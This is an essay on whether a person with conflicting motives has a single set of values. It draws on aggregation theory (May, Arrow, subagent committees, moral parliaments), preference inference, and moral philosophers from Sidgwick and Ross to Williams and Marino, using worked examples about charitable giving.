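Suppose Ines has three motives that bear on where her 300 euros should go. Family loyalty favours her brother, and puts the nets second because malaria killed her grandfather. Attachment to her town favours the hospice, then her brother, who lives nearby. Concern for welfare favours the nets, then the hospice. The table gives each motive's scores.

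| | Brother | Hospice | Nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family loyalty | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Attachment to her town | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Concern for welfare | 0 | 3 | 10 |

The simplest rule multiplies each motive's scores by a fixed weight and adds them up. If all the weights are 1, her brother gets 15, the nets 14 and the hospice 13. If concern for welfare counts double, the nets get 24, the hospice 16 and her brother 15. Whatever the weights, each option has one total, so her preferences can't form a cycle. As long as the weights and scores stay the same, she will act as if she were maximising a single sum, and she will pass tests of consistency such as GARP.

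This Ines has one set of values in a straightforward sense. She cares about three things and has a settled view of how much of one is worth how much of another, though she hasn't systematised her values in Ngo's sense.

But it matters where the weights come from. If the weight on family loyalty triples whenever her brother has just phoned, how much she gives depends on whether he has called recently. Even stable weights may measure only the strength of each motive. A heavy drinker could trade money and health for alcohol at much the same rate for twenty years and reject that rate every time he thought about it. An economist could still call the rate his preference, but it would be strange to say it was what he valued.

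### Majority rule and May's marriage partners

Now suppose that Ines's motives can only rank the options, and that she follows the majority of her motives whenever she compares two options. Family loyalty and concern for welfare both rank the nets above the hospice. Attachment to her town and concern for welfare both rank the hospice above her brother. Family loyalty and attachment to her town both rank her brother above the nets. She therefore prefers the nets to the hospice, the hospice to her brother, and her brother to the nets, although each motive ranks the three options consistently.

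The mathematician Kenneth May thought people do choose like this. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that the economic theory of utility often "cannot reflect, even to an approximation" what individuals prefer. He had asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time, without letting them call a pair equal. The partners ranked as follows.

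| | Intelligence | Beauty | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner x | First | Third | Second |
| Partner y | Second | First | Third |
| Partner z | Third | Second | First |

Seventeen of the students, or 27 per cent, chose x over y, y over z and z over x. In each pair, they chose the partner who was better in two of the three respects.

The 27 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a circle a quarter of the time. The direction of the circles is more striking, since all seventeen went the same way and coin-tossers would go each way equally often. But if each of those three choices was the more popular one in the group, accidental circles would mostly go that way too. Each student chose only once from each pair, so we can't tell who would have repeated the circle. In later experiments, where people chose repeatedly between potential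 partners, stable rankings explained their choices better than circular preferences did.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to distinguish circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, from mistakes. People usually decide faster, and make fewer mistakes, when they like one option much more than the other. If a circle came from a mistake, at least one of the choices in it should have been slow. The researchers reanalysed two experiments in which people had chosen between the same gambles many times. In one, participants' usual choices formed a circle in 21 per cent of the cases where they could have, and just over half of those circles contained only fast choices. In the other, they formed a circle in 15 per cent of cases, and 90 per cent of those circles contained only fast choices. A stricter version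 of the test also found many circles that, the researchers argue, no stable ranking with random errors could produce.

The most common circular preferences came from a series of small trades. Participants repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which returned them to the gamble they had started with. So it seems that people who weigh only two considerations sometimes trade one for the other at a rate that depends on the size of the change. However, these were gambles for money, and most of the possible circles did not occur.

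Circular preferences aren't good evidence that someone has several motives, either. *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (2020) points out that one person can run into the paradox just by comparing risky options. Suppose there are three bags of three tickets, worth 2, 4 and 9 euros in the first bag, 1, 6 and 8 in the second, and 3, 5 and 7 in the third. Given two of the bags, a man who cares only about money always draws from the one more likely to give the bigger prize. He will choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, because in each case the bag he chooses wins in five of the nine possible pairs of draws.

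Majority rule gives Ines a more serious problem when she has to choose one of the three recipients. Suppose she compares two of the appeals and then compares the winner with the third. If she starts with her brother and the hospice, the hospice wins and then loses to the nets. If she starts with the hospice and the nets, the nets win and then lose to her brother. Whichever appeal she leaves until last wins, so the result depends on the order in which she opens her post. Each of the three motives may be truly hers, but it would be misleading to say that on Tuesday she valued her brother most.

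### Arrow's theorem inside one person

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that majority rule is not the only voting rule with problems of this kind. If there are at least three options, no rule for combining several voters' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- Whatever rankings the voters have, the rule produces a complete ranking for the group, with no circles.
- If every voter ranks one option above another, so does the group.
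- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's preferences.

The proof doesn't require the voters to be people. Levi (1982) observes that Hobbes discussed a sovereign's decisions in the same way whether the sovereign was one person, a parliament or all the citizens. Similarly, if we replace the voters with Ines's motives, the theorem implies that she can't combine their rankings without violating at least one of the conditions. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, disputed the common assumption that individuals are the easy case and that their choices accurately reflect what they value.

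But some of the conditions are much less attractive for a person than for a society. Citizens have a right to a say, but it is hard to see what Ines would owe to her attachment to her town. If her concern for welfare overruled everything else, it would be a dictator in Arrow's sense, and she would meet the other three conditions. That is roughly how Ngo describes a utilitarian, and a contented utilitarian need not object to it.

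The biggest difference between a person and a society is that a person may be able to compare how strong her motives are. Arrow's rule can use only the order in which each voter ranks the options, because many economists of his time saw no meaningful way to compare different people's satisfaction. But Ines can say, "I'd be a little sorry about the hospice, but I couldn't live with myself if my brother lost his flat." If she is right, she can give her motives fixed weights, which produce a ranking without a dictator. Fixed weights violate Arrow's third condition, because her ranking of two options can change when one motive becomes stronger, even if every motive still puts them in the same order. That seems quite reasonable for an individual.

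But Ines's comparison may not be reliable. If the "stronger" motive is just the one that wins, she can't tell which is stronger until she knows what she will choose, and the weights don't explain her choice. She has other evidence, such as how long she would regret each choice and what else she would give up to avoid it. This is more than we usually have when comparing two strangers, but someone who has never had to choose between her brother and the hospice may not know how they compare.

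The philosopher Susan Hurley pointed out another difference in 1985. Voters can rank the same three parties in any order, so a voting rule has to handle every combination of rankings, as Arrow's first condition demands. Ines can't rank the hospice above the nets on welfare unless the facts about how much good they do are different, and then she would be choosing between different options. Her rule therefore doesn't have to handle every combination. This is a good reason to doubt that the theorem rules out a coherent person. It doesn't help Ines much, because her existing rankings form a cycle under majority rule, and she still needs another rule.

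### A veto for each part

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth considers a committee that changes its pizza only if no member objects. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Neither objects to swapping a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But the first member will veto a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the second will veto the reverse. The committee doesn't rank pepperoni against mushroom. It keeps whichever it has, and never trades in a circle or pays to end up where it began.

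Pavel might be like this. His father lives in his own flat, and Pavel's devotion to him vetoes the move to a care home. If his father had moved years ago and the money were already going to the nets, Pavel's concern for strangers might veto bringing him back. In that case, "Does he value his father's happiness above the children's lives?" would have no answer, and only the history would explain which one he pays for. He could still have definite preferences about other things. For instance, he would prefer an equally good nurse at a lower price, because that would serve both motives.

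Wentworth argues that any preferences that don't go in circles, over a limited number of options, could belong to a committee of this kind. He takes this as support for the idea that people consist of many negotiating parts. But a commenter pointed out that the result depends mostly on the veto rule, and that with other rules a group of parts could produce almost any pattern of choices. Wentworth agreed about the veto rule.

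The commenter gave an example, credited to the researcher Andrew Critch, in which only one part can retaliate. One part of a woman wants to work and another wants friends. When she works and sees nobody, the part that wants friends sabotages the work until she burns out. She then moves to having friends without work, and eventually to having both. Judging by her behaviour, she ranks burnout above work. Her ranking is complete and has no cycles, yet one part would rather be working and neither prefers burnout. So a person's behaviour can be perfectly consistent without matching anything they value.

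Wentworth withdrew part of his argument four years after the first post. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he says that Nate Soares, another researcher, had convinced him that parts with vetoes could do better by making a deal. In his example, again about pizza, John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They receive random offers to swap the pizza they share. If they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom or anchovy, although both like pepperoni more than mushroom.

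Suppose John agrees to allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If one kind of swap comes up more often than the other, they can allow it only some of the time, at random, so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. They will then have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits them both. While both promises hold, they have a complete ranking of pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom.

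If motives could make deals like this, a person with vetoes might gradually acquire a single ranking without ever reflecting on her values. Wentworth presents the argument as a sketch. It assumes that both sides expect the same offers and can bind themselves in advance, but a person's motives can't make binding agreements. The closest she can come is a resolution of the sort Ainslie describes, which she may break when the next offer arrives. Philosophers disagree about whether leaving options unranked is irrational, but people evidently can do so for a long time.

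### Bargaining and the moral parliament

A person could also treat her motives as parties to a bargain. The most developed version of this idea comes from work on moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed that someone with this uncertainty should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be correct. He called this "a kind of metaphor" that seemed to get things roughly right.

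Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, worked out the rules in more detail. The delegates negotiate and trade votes, believing that a lottery will pick the winner and that each option's chance will equal its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to make concessions, because every vote for an option it dislikes makes that option more likely to win. In fact there is no lottery, and the option with the most votes wins.

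Their example is Kira, who can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She thinks it 40 per cent likely that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent likely that the welfare of vertebrates such as pigs matters too, 10 per cent likely that even clams count, and 20 per cent likely that eating pork is simply forbidden. If she follows the most likely theory, she will order the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she will order the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry. Few delegates like it best, but none strongly object to it, whereas most object to the pie and a few object strongly to the clams.

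We can try the same rules on Pavel's motives. Suppose his devotion to his father has 70 delegates and his concern for strangers has 30, and they score his options like this.

| | Devotion to his father | Concern for strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the nurse as now | 10 | 1 |
| Part-time nurse, the rest to the nets | 6 | 6 |
| Care home, all the money to the nets | 1 | 10 |

With fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, keeping the nurse gets a score of 7.3, the part-time nurse 6 and the care home 3.7. The part-time nurse, which is the compromise, would come first only if each weight were between about 0.44 and 0.56. Newberry and Ord regard this tendency to favour extreme options as a weakness of adding up scores.

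In the parliament, without a deal, the lottery's average score is 7.3 for devotion and 3.7 for concern for strangers. If 30 delegates from each side agreed to vote for the part-time nurse, the lottery would give that compromise a 60 per cent chance and the present arrangement 40 per cent, raising the averages to 7.6 and 4. Both sides accept the deal, and the part-time nurse wins by 60 votes to 40.

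But since there is no lottery, devotion gets 6 for certain, less than the 7.3 its delegates expected without a deal. They agreed only because they didn't know that they could have outvoted the others. Newberry and Ord admit that real politicians would see through this, but say that in a thought experiment we can stipulate that the delegates don't. Pavel can't stipulate this about his own motives. He could work through the procedure on paper and resolve to accept the result, but his devotion might still lead him to reject it once he understood how it had lost.

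It is also unclear what should decide how many delegates each side gets. For Kira, the number depends on how likely she thinks each moral theory is to be correct, so if she became certain of one, the others would get none. Pavel could be certain about ethics and still be divided, since he may love his father without thinking that love is the correct moral theory. The number of delegates for each of his motives would have to depend on how strong the motive is or on how much influence he thinks it should have, and those can differ.

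The parliament's preferences can also form a circle. Newberry and Ord describe three equally likely theories whose rankings have the same pattern as those of Ines's motives. Putting many decisions to the parliament together can reduce the problem, because a theory's delegates can then give way on decisions that matter little to the theory and insist on those that matter a lot. If the parliament settled every decision of a lifetime at once, the circles would disappear, but nobody could work out what it would decide.

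Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, replace the imagined debate with the mathematics of bargaining. One standard solution takes each side's gain over what it would get without an agreement, multiplies the two gains, and selects the option with the highest product. Suppose Pavel would be paralysed without an agreement, leaving both motives with a score of zero. The solution is then the part-time nurse, with a product of 36 against 10 for each of the other options. But if he would go on paying the nurse, his devotion already gets its best outcome, and any compromise would make that outcome worse. The result therefore depends on what Pavel does while he is undecided, which might be a matter of habit.

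A bargain between Pavel's motives could still count as his values if it passes some reasonable tests that the examples suggest. The result should not depend on things he doesn't care about, such as which appeal he reads last. There should be no available alternative that is better by some of his motives and worse by none, as there was to burnout in Critch's example. And unlike the drinker, he should be willing to keep the result if he understood how he had reached it. Fixed weights can pass all of these tests, and so can a bargain he would accept with that understanding. If the result passes, he has one set of values, even if the motives behind it remain separate and sometimes painful. When a rule leaves two options unranked, he has one set of values about some matters and no settled view about others.

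### Opposite values that fit the same behaviour

Applying these tests requires us to know what Pavel's motives are and how he combines them, and we mostly have to infer this from what he does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in a 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour alone can't settle the matter. They treat behaviour as the product of a person's values and a procedure for making decisions, which may be a bad one. Since we observe only the product, we can explain it with almost any values if we choose a suitable procedure. For example:

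1. Pavel wants his father to be comfortable, and always does what best achieves his aims.
2. Pavel wants his father to be miserable, and always does what worst achieves his aims.

Both explanations make the same predictions about what he will do for his father, including that he will pay the nurse. A third possibility is that he has no values, and his procedure is just a list of what he does in each situation.

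We normally prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this doesn't help. The second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first, because it only reverses the values and the procedure. Strange explanations may even be simpler than the true one, since the true one has to include the particular mistakes a person tends to make.

A traditional philosophical answer to puzzles like this is Donald Davidson's principle of charity. He argued that we can understand other people only if we assume that they are mostly right about the world and mostly reasonable in what they want and do. Charity rules out the reading on which Pavel wants his father to be miserable and fails every time to make him so. Armstrong and Mindermann would reply that we did not learn this assumption from Pavel's behaviour. That is true, but we make the same assumption about everyone we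 meet, and without it we could not learn what anybody wants.

Charity is less useful for settling the disagreement between Ngo and Kulveit. Pavel could value only welfare and be bad at acting on that value, or he could value both welfare and his father and be fairly good at balancing them. We will choose the second explanation if we are charitable about his competence, but the first if we are charitable about his description of himself.

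Evidence from beyond his choices can help, though it also needs interpreting. We can use response times, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did, to identify which of his decisions were close and so might have been slips. But the reversed Pavel would find the same decisions close, so response times can't rule him out. If Pavel regrets paying the nurse, this suggests that he made a mistake by his own standards, but only if we assume that people regret acting against their values. We have good grounds to assume this, because we know from our own lives what regret is usually about. Regret is still weaker evidence in someone who has learned from his friends that a good utilitarian ought to feel guilty.

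Inferring how a person combines her motives is just as hard. With equal weights, Ines ranks her brother first, the nets second and the hospice third. Family loyalty alone gives the same ranking, so we can't tell from her choices among the three whether she balances three concerns or has only one. We could find out by changing something that is relevant to only one of the motives. Suppose the nets became twice as effective, raising their welfare score to 20. If she uses equal weights, the nets will now score 24 to her brother's 15, and she will choose the nets. If only family loyalty counts, she will keep giving to him.

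### Values that are not separate items

This test assumes that we can change what one motive responds to without disturbing the rest. In *Ah Motiva 2*, the blogger TsviBT doubts that human values are separate enough for this. He calls them "diasystemic", meaning that each value is made up of many elements of the mind that also do other things.

TsviBT's main example is friendship. Someone who has a friend notices him in the street sooner than she would notice an acquaintance. She is used to exercising certain skills with him, and she misses him when she uses them alone. These habits support each other and can repair the friendship after the two drift apart, because catching sight of him brings back the old feeling. TsviBT asks what would be left if we deleted everything she knows about her friend and kept only the warm feeling. He thinks the feeling might soon fade, with nothing to draw her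 back into their old ways of being together.

He makes a similar point about liking blueberries. To value them, he has to know what they are, and he knows this partly through picking them up and learning to spot them. He therefore sees no clean way to separate the value from the parts of his mind that recognise and reach for blueberries.

TsviBT relies on examples like these rather than experiments, and he allows that things could be different. A person could write down that someone is a good friend and trust the note, which would put the value partly in one place. But his description of friendship is plausible, and it suggests that the table of Ines's motives is tidier than any real person's motives are. She cares about the hospice because a nurse there was kind to her mother, who was also her brother's mother, so many of the same memories may support her attachments to the hospice and to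 her brother. If she quarrelled with him, the hospice might come to matter less to her as well.

She could still have one set of values, because she could rank her options in a stable way that she endorses, whether or not her mind contains three separate things that produce the ranking. But we would have reason to doubt that the weights and scores describe components we could find and measure one by one.

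If TsviBT is right, systematising a value is also harder than it sounds. For Pavel's devotion to become a mere instance of his concern for welfare, what he notices, what he remembers and how he plans his week would all have to change, and learning a principle doesn't do that by itself. TsviBT thinks some values are less entangled with the rest of the mind, such as wanting to settle questions by parliamentary procedure. He compares this to a table that touches the things resting on it but remains separate from them. A newly adopted utilitarianism could be like that. Pavel could use it to judge his attachments, and might sometimes overrule them, while the habits that make up his love for his father stayed the same.

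## Whether conflicts between values call for a single system

Ines could keep her three motives separate, give each a fixed weight and never contradict herself. Many philosophers have thought that a reasonable person should also find a principle that explains those weights. Without one, they say, she has no good reason to choose either her brother's rent or the hospice's appeal when both come in the same week.

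### The argument from conflict

The argument for a single system goes like this:

1. A person's values sometimes conflict.
2. If she has no principle for settling a conflict, either there is no answer about what she should do or her answer is arbitrary.
3. She should have answers that aren't arbitrary.
4. So she should bring her values under a common principle.

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick aimed a version of this argument at people who took several moral rules to be self-evident, such as telling the truth, being just and obeying authority. He couldn't deduce utilitarianism from their rules, because a utilitarian must sometimes break them, so he tried to show that the rules were inadequate on their own. People allow exceptions to truthfulness without having a principle for choosing them. Their idea of justice is vague, and they word the rules differently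 from one another. The rules also conflict, so "we require some higher principle to decide the issue thus raised". He thought utilitarianism could be that principle and could also explain why the ordinary rules are usually right.

In the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick wrote that the "fundamental assumption" of ethics is that in any circumstances there is one thing a person ought to do, and that she can know what it is. Anyone who shares this assumption will see an unresolved conflict between values as a sign that her morality is unfinished.

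Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, called the question of how to weigh competing principles the priority problem, and called a list of principles without weights "half a conception" of justice. In his example, a conception of justice holds that society should produce as much satisfaction as possible and distribute it equally. Suppose one policy would give a total of 100 and an equality score of 0.5 (where 1 is perfect equality), and another would give 120 and 0.4. Someone who multiplies the two numbers gets 50 and 48, so she prefers the first policy. Someone who cares more about the total, and squares it before multiplying, gets 5,000 and 5,760, so she prefers the second. Both accept the same two principles, and both are consistent. But if neither can say why her weights are better, Rawls thinks "the means of rational discussion have come to an end".

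Ngo's version, in *Value systematization*, concerns a single mind. He says that unsystematised values are often "inapplicable or underdefined", so working out what they imply is slow and hard. He compares people who hold such values to religious scholars who endlessly debate how each rule in the Bible or the Torah applies to modern life.

Rawls's reason for wanting a principle doesn't directly apply to Ines. He was looking for standards that citizens with different interests could agree on. He says that if people's judgements of priority were similar, it wouldn't matter in practice whether anyone could state the principles behind them. Ines doesn't have to persuade anybody before she gives away her own 300 euros. If she shared a bank account with a spouse, she would have more need for weights she could explain.

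The argument also has a gap, because even if every conflict needs a principle to settle it, different conflicts could need different principles. Rawls himself proposed a "lexical order", in which people satisfy one principle fully before they consider the next. Pavel could adopt such an order by putting his father's safety first and then doing the most good with whatever money is left. Since his father would be safe in the public care home, Pavel would move him there and send the nurse's wages to the net charity. He would have a definite answer without treating his father's safety as merely part of the general welfare.

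This works only because the first demand has a limit. If Pavel's first principle were to make his father as happy as possible, he would never get to the nets. Rawls makes the same point about the principle of utility, which would make every later principle redundant if it came first. He also admits that a lexical order can't in general be strictly correct. Pavel's order would require him to let any number of children die rather than accept the slightest risk to his father. So a lexical order may be a crude way to settle conflicts, but Pavel could use one without having a single overriding value.

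### Ross and the appeal to judgement

W. D. Ross thought that people could manage without a master principle or a fixed order. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) gives a provisional list of what he calls prima facie duties: keeping promises, making up for wrongs we have done, returning favours, distributing happiness according to merit, helping others, improving ourselves, and not injuring people. Keeping a promise, for example, is a person's duty unless some other morally important feature of the situation outweighs it. When these duties conflict, she has to study the situation until she forms "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one of them is more pressing.

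For example, a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose should break the promise if he can prevent a serious accident. A utilitarian would say this is because preventing the accident does more good. Ross says it is because the man also has a duty to relieve distress, which is the stronger duty here. To separate the two explanations, Ross imagines a case in which keeping a promise and helping someone else would do exactly equal amounts of good. A utilitarian should then be indifferent, but Ross has no doubt that we should keep the promise. He thinks utilitarians treat other people only as possible beneficiaries, although they may also be our creditors, parents, spouses or friends.

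On this view, Pavel owes his father gratitude and owes strangers help, and he has to judge which matters more here. He can't assume that he should choose the nurse. Ross thinks keeping a promise normally comes before helping others, but not when the promise is trivial and the good at stake is very great. Saving several children's lives a year is a great good to weigh against a more familiar flat.

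Ross considers the objection that his view offers no principle for deciding what to do when duties conflict. He first replies that his opponents have the same problem. G. E. Moore, for example, thought that we should produce the most good and that several different things are good. To choose between more knowledge and more pleasure, he too must rely on an opinion that he can't derive from anything else. Ross adds that even people who count only pleasure can't really use their principle to decide, because the effects of an act are too various to add up.

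The reply works against Moore but is weaker against someone like Sidgwick, for whom happiness is the only ultimate good. Sidgwick can say that the right answer depends on how much happiness each act would produce, and that we just have trouble finding it. Ross can also say that there is a right answer, but when two careful people disagree about whether gratitude outweighs a stranger's need, he can't say what would make one of them right.

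Their answers still aren't arbitrary in the worst sense, which would mean that nothing about the case supports them, as when someone tosses a coin. If Ines gives to her brother because he will lose his flat this week and the hospice has enough money until June, she has a reason, and she would change her mind if she learned that his landlord had agreed to wait. Her decision is arbitrary only in the sense that she can't derive it from a general rule. Sidgwick's principle is underived too. In the seventh edition of *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), he says that he sees the rightness of promoting universal happiness as clearly as any axiom of arithmetic, and he doesn't derive it from anything further. A utilitarian's reasons rest on one underived claim, while Ross's rest on many. Having fewer may be an advantage, but someone who relies on many still has reasons.

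Ross also denied that we should expect all duties to have the same source. He finds that he ought to do one thing because he promised to, and another because he has wronged someone. If he can't reduce either reason to the other, he sees no ground for insisting that a reduction must exist. He would welcome a better classification if reflection produced one, but warns against "a hastily reached simplicity". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Annette Baier went further and argued that moral norms may be imprecise and refer to one another without forming any hierarchy. For example, someone may need to understand kindness to know which truths honesty requires her to volunteer, and honesty to know when a comforting remark is really kind.

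Bias is a more serious worry about judgement. Without a rule to constrain him, Pavel may find gratitude the weightier duty every time his father is involved. Nobody has found a way to make judgement immune to bias, but Pavel can take precautions without adopting a single principle. He could ask what he would advise a colleague with the same father and the same income, or decide how much is reasonable before he looks at the nursing agencies' brochures. A utilitarian needs similar precautions, since he has to estimate consequences and may estimate them in his own favour.

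### Settling conflicts by feel

In the discussion of Ngo's post, Thane Ruthenis pointed out that deontologists whose rules clash may hesitate for a long time, but eventually do one thing or the other. He suggested modelling such a person as having two measures of how good an act is, one for each rule, and choosing the act with the highest total. Another commenter asked why people shouldn't just go with whichever value feels stronger at the moment, as they do all the time.

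Ngo replied that this misdescribes deontologists, who reject maximising a total. Their rules and habits of thought also support several lines of reasoning that lead to different answers. For example, someone may think it right to pull a lever that diverts a trolley towards one person and wrong to push a man in front of it, but also think that killing with a lever is morally no different from killing with one's hands.

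Ruthenis then proposed a way to turn any rule into a number. We can treat a rule as a prediction about what the person will do, and score each act by the logarithm of the probability the rule gives it. Suppose a woman's rule about honesty gives a 99 per cent probability that she will tell the truth, and she has to choose between lying and breaking a promise. The table shows the totals for two possible versions of her rule about promises.

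| Probability that she keeps a promise | Lie and keep the promise | Tell the truth and break the promise | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −4.63 | −3.92 | Breaks the promise |
| 99.5% | −4.61 | −5.31 | Lies |

Ngo answered that the proposal only moves the problem, because the result depends on numbers that nothing has fixed. He added that the result is very sensitive to those numbers, because the cases in which two rules clash are a tiny part of what the rules cover. The table supports him, since both versions of the woman tell the truth and keep their promises on nearly every ordinary day. We could therefore learn little about which version she is from her past conduct or her stated rules. Ruthenis is right that she will do something, but there may be no fact about what her values favour until she does it.

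Kaj Sotala thought that such decisions could improve the rules. If a person decides by gut feeling that keeping a promise should take priority in some situation, her mind can store the decision as a special case, which makes her rules a little more precise. He compared this to expertise in chess, citing the player Josh Waitzkin. A beginner learns fixed values for the pieces, then general principles, then exceptions to the principles, and eventually sees what a knight is worth in a particular position without consulting any rule. Somebody objected that chess has a single aim, to win. Sotala replied that the learning works the same way whether the feedback is a lost game or a feeling that things turned out badly by the person's own values.

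This is a plausible description of how people become wise about moral conflicts, and it answers the charge that unsystematised values must stay undefined. But a chess player can't easily mistake a loss for a win, whereas if Pavel decides for the nurse and feels good about it, that may be because he decided well or because he got what he wanted. So learning gradually in this way depends on feedback he can't produce for himself, such as the reactions of people who don't share his interest in the outcome.

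Ruthenis also described a way to reduce conflict without finding a deeper principle. If one value always loses to the others, a person may as well stop considering it. Ines's dislike of distant institutions, for example, might never change where her money goes, in which case she could drop it. Ruthenis stressed that this isn't how anyone gets from deontology to utilitarianism. Dropping such a value leaves the person's choices as they were, whereas Ngo's systematisation can change them.

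Ngo eventually made his claim conditional, saying that people will systematise their values to the extent that they value simplicity, or that they have an incomplete picture of the world and want well-defined preferences over a wide range of situations. This is a reasonable prediction about people who want those things, but it doesn't give someone like Ines, who is content to work out each new case when it arrives, a reason to want them.

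### Conflicts that have no answer

Sidgwick hoped to show that every practical question has one rational answer, but he found a conflict he couldn't settle. He thought it reasonable to promote everyone's happiness, and also reasonable to promote one's own. If utilitarian duty requires a man to risk his life, sympathy may give him some reward for doing so, but Sidgwick doubted it would be enough. Most people feel far more for a spouse or a child than for mankind, so sympathy can even strengthen the case against duty when duty would harm the people they love.

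If God rewarded duty, the two aims would coincide, but Sidgwick couldn't establish this by ethics alone. Without some such guarantee, he saw "an ultimate and fundamental contradiction" in our ideas of what is reasonable. He thought it would then be reasonable to give up the hope of making morality completely rational, but not to abandon morality itself. According to *A More Reasonable Ghost*, philosophers usually read him as finding rational egoism as defensible as utilitarianism. So Sidgwick, one of the most careful defenders of a single principle for settling conflicts between values, ended with two principles and no way to decide between them.

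Thomas Nagel thought we should expect conflicts like this. In his essay *The Fragmentation of Value*, he distinguishes obligations to particular people, general rights, the welfare of everyone affected, the worth of achievements such as scientific discoveries, and commitment to one's own projects. Some of these concern what happens, and others concern what a particular person does or whom she does it to. Nagel doubted that we could put such different reasons on one scale. Like Ross, he believed that people can often judge well without being able to justify their judgement fully. But he also thought that in some dilemmas each of two incompatible acts has decisive support, so the choice will be arbitrary however much the person knows.

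Isaiah Berlin made a similar claim about whole societies and ways of life. He argued that great goods such as liberty and equality, or justice and mercy, can exclude one another, and that a perfect life containing all of them is inconceivable. We must therefore choose, and may lose something irreplaceable whatever we choose. He still thought that people could usually reason about a particular situation, balancing claims and reaching compromises, even though no general ranking of the values was available.

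If Nagel and Berlin are right, the demand that a person always have a non-arbitrary answer is too strong, because nobody can be at fault for lacking an answer that doesn't exist. A person might, however, be at fault for inventing a principle to produce one.

It is hard to tell whether a question has no answer or has one we don't know. Suppose Ines can't say whether it would be better to give 300 euros to her brother or to the hospice. If the two gifts were exactly equal, adding five euros to her brother's should make it the better one. If she still can't decide, she doesn't see them as exactly equal. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that neither option is better and that they aren't equal either. But Ines would also be undecided if one option were clearly better and she didn't know which, so her indecision doesn't show that the question has no answer.

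Sidgwick's assumption that there is always one right thing to do is therefore hard to refute. It is also hard to support, since the evidence would have to come from conflicts that people have resolved, and the hard conflicts are hard because people haven't resolved them. A person in Ines's position can investigate for as long as the decision merits, and then choose. If she was wrong to think there was no answer, a simple principle adopted to avoid the discomfort might well have given her the wrong one.

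### Regret and the value that loses

Bernard Williams thought that philosophers look for a single system partly because they treat conflicts between values like conflicts between beliefs. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), he argued that the two are quite different. Suppose a man believes that his train leaves at three and also that it leaves at four. When he notices the conflict, he knows that at least one of the beliefs is false. If he then learns that the train leaves at four, he gives up the other belief. He may wish he could get home earlier, but he won't feel that he has failed to do justice to his old belief.

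Suppose Ines promises to help her brother move house on Saturday, and that morning the hospice asks her to sit with a dying patient who has nobody else. She goes to the hospice and is sure that she should. She will probably still regret letting her brother down, apologise to him, and offer to carry boxes on Sunday. Williams thought that such regret can be reasonable, because the conflict gives her no reason to think that either claim on her was false, and acting on one doesn't cancel the other. He complained that many moral theories eliminate the claim that a person doesn't act on, and so can't make sense of her regret.

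A utilitarian can explain some of this. Her brother's disappointment is a real loss of welfare, even if the patient gained more, and an apology will make him feel better. People who feel bad about breaking promises also tend to keep them. But Ines may regret the broken promise even if her brother quickly found stronger helpers and had a wonderful day. A utilitarian would then have to say that her regret is useful as a habit but mistaken in this case. Williams would say she is right to notice that she owed her brother something and didn't provide it.

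Ines's regret is better evidence about what she values than about which moral theory is true. It shows that her promise still mattered to her after she had decided, but she might have been taught to feel that way, as people can feel guilty about breaking a rule they have long rejected. Lasting regret is also compatible with a common ranking of her values. If she gives her brother and the hospice fixed weights, one will outweigh the other, and she may still mind about the one she didn't choose. But Williams's argument does undermine the idea that conflict between values is a defect in itself, like believing two incompatible things about a train.

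His later essay *Conflicts of Values* suggests that when people need to reduce such conflict, the need is social or personal, not logical. A public official who closes one hospital to keep another open has to explain the decision to strangers, which is a good reason to have explicit principles. Rawls wanted principles for a similar purpose. A person can also find a particular conflict miserable to live with. If Pavel lies awake every time he pays the nurse, he has a reason to do something about it, though settling on a fixed sum for his father might help as much as deciding that only welfare matters.

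### Treating like cases alike

Someone could accept all this and still want her moral views to be coherent. In *Moral Reasoning in a Pluralistic World* (2015), the philosopher Patricia Marino argues that more coherent views need not have fewer principles. Most of us, she argues, value several different things, including benevolence, fairness, loyalty, honesty and liberty, and we can reason well about how to apply them without trying to reduce their number. She thinks that philosophers who build a preference for few and simple principles into the meaning of "coherence" unfairly disadvantage people with many values.

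On Marino's account, coherence mainly requires a person to treat similar cases alike. If Ines thinks her brother's carelessness with money is a reason to give him less, she should think the same about an equally careless cousin, unless she can point to a relevant difference. She can meet this standard with several values, and having only one does not guarantee that she will.

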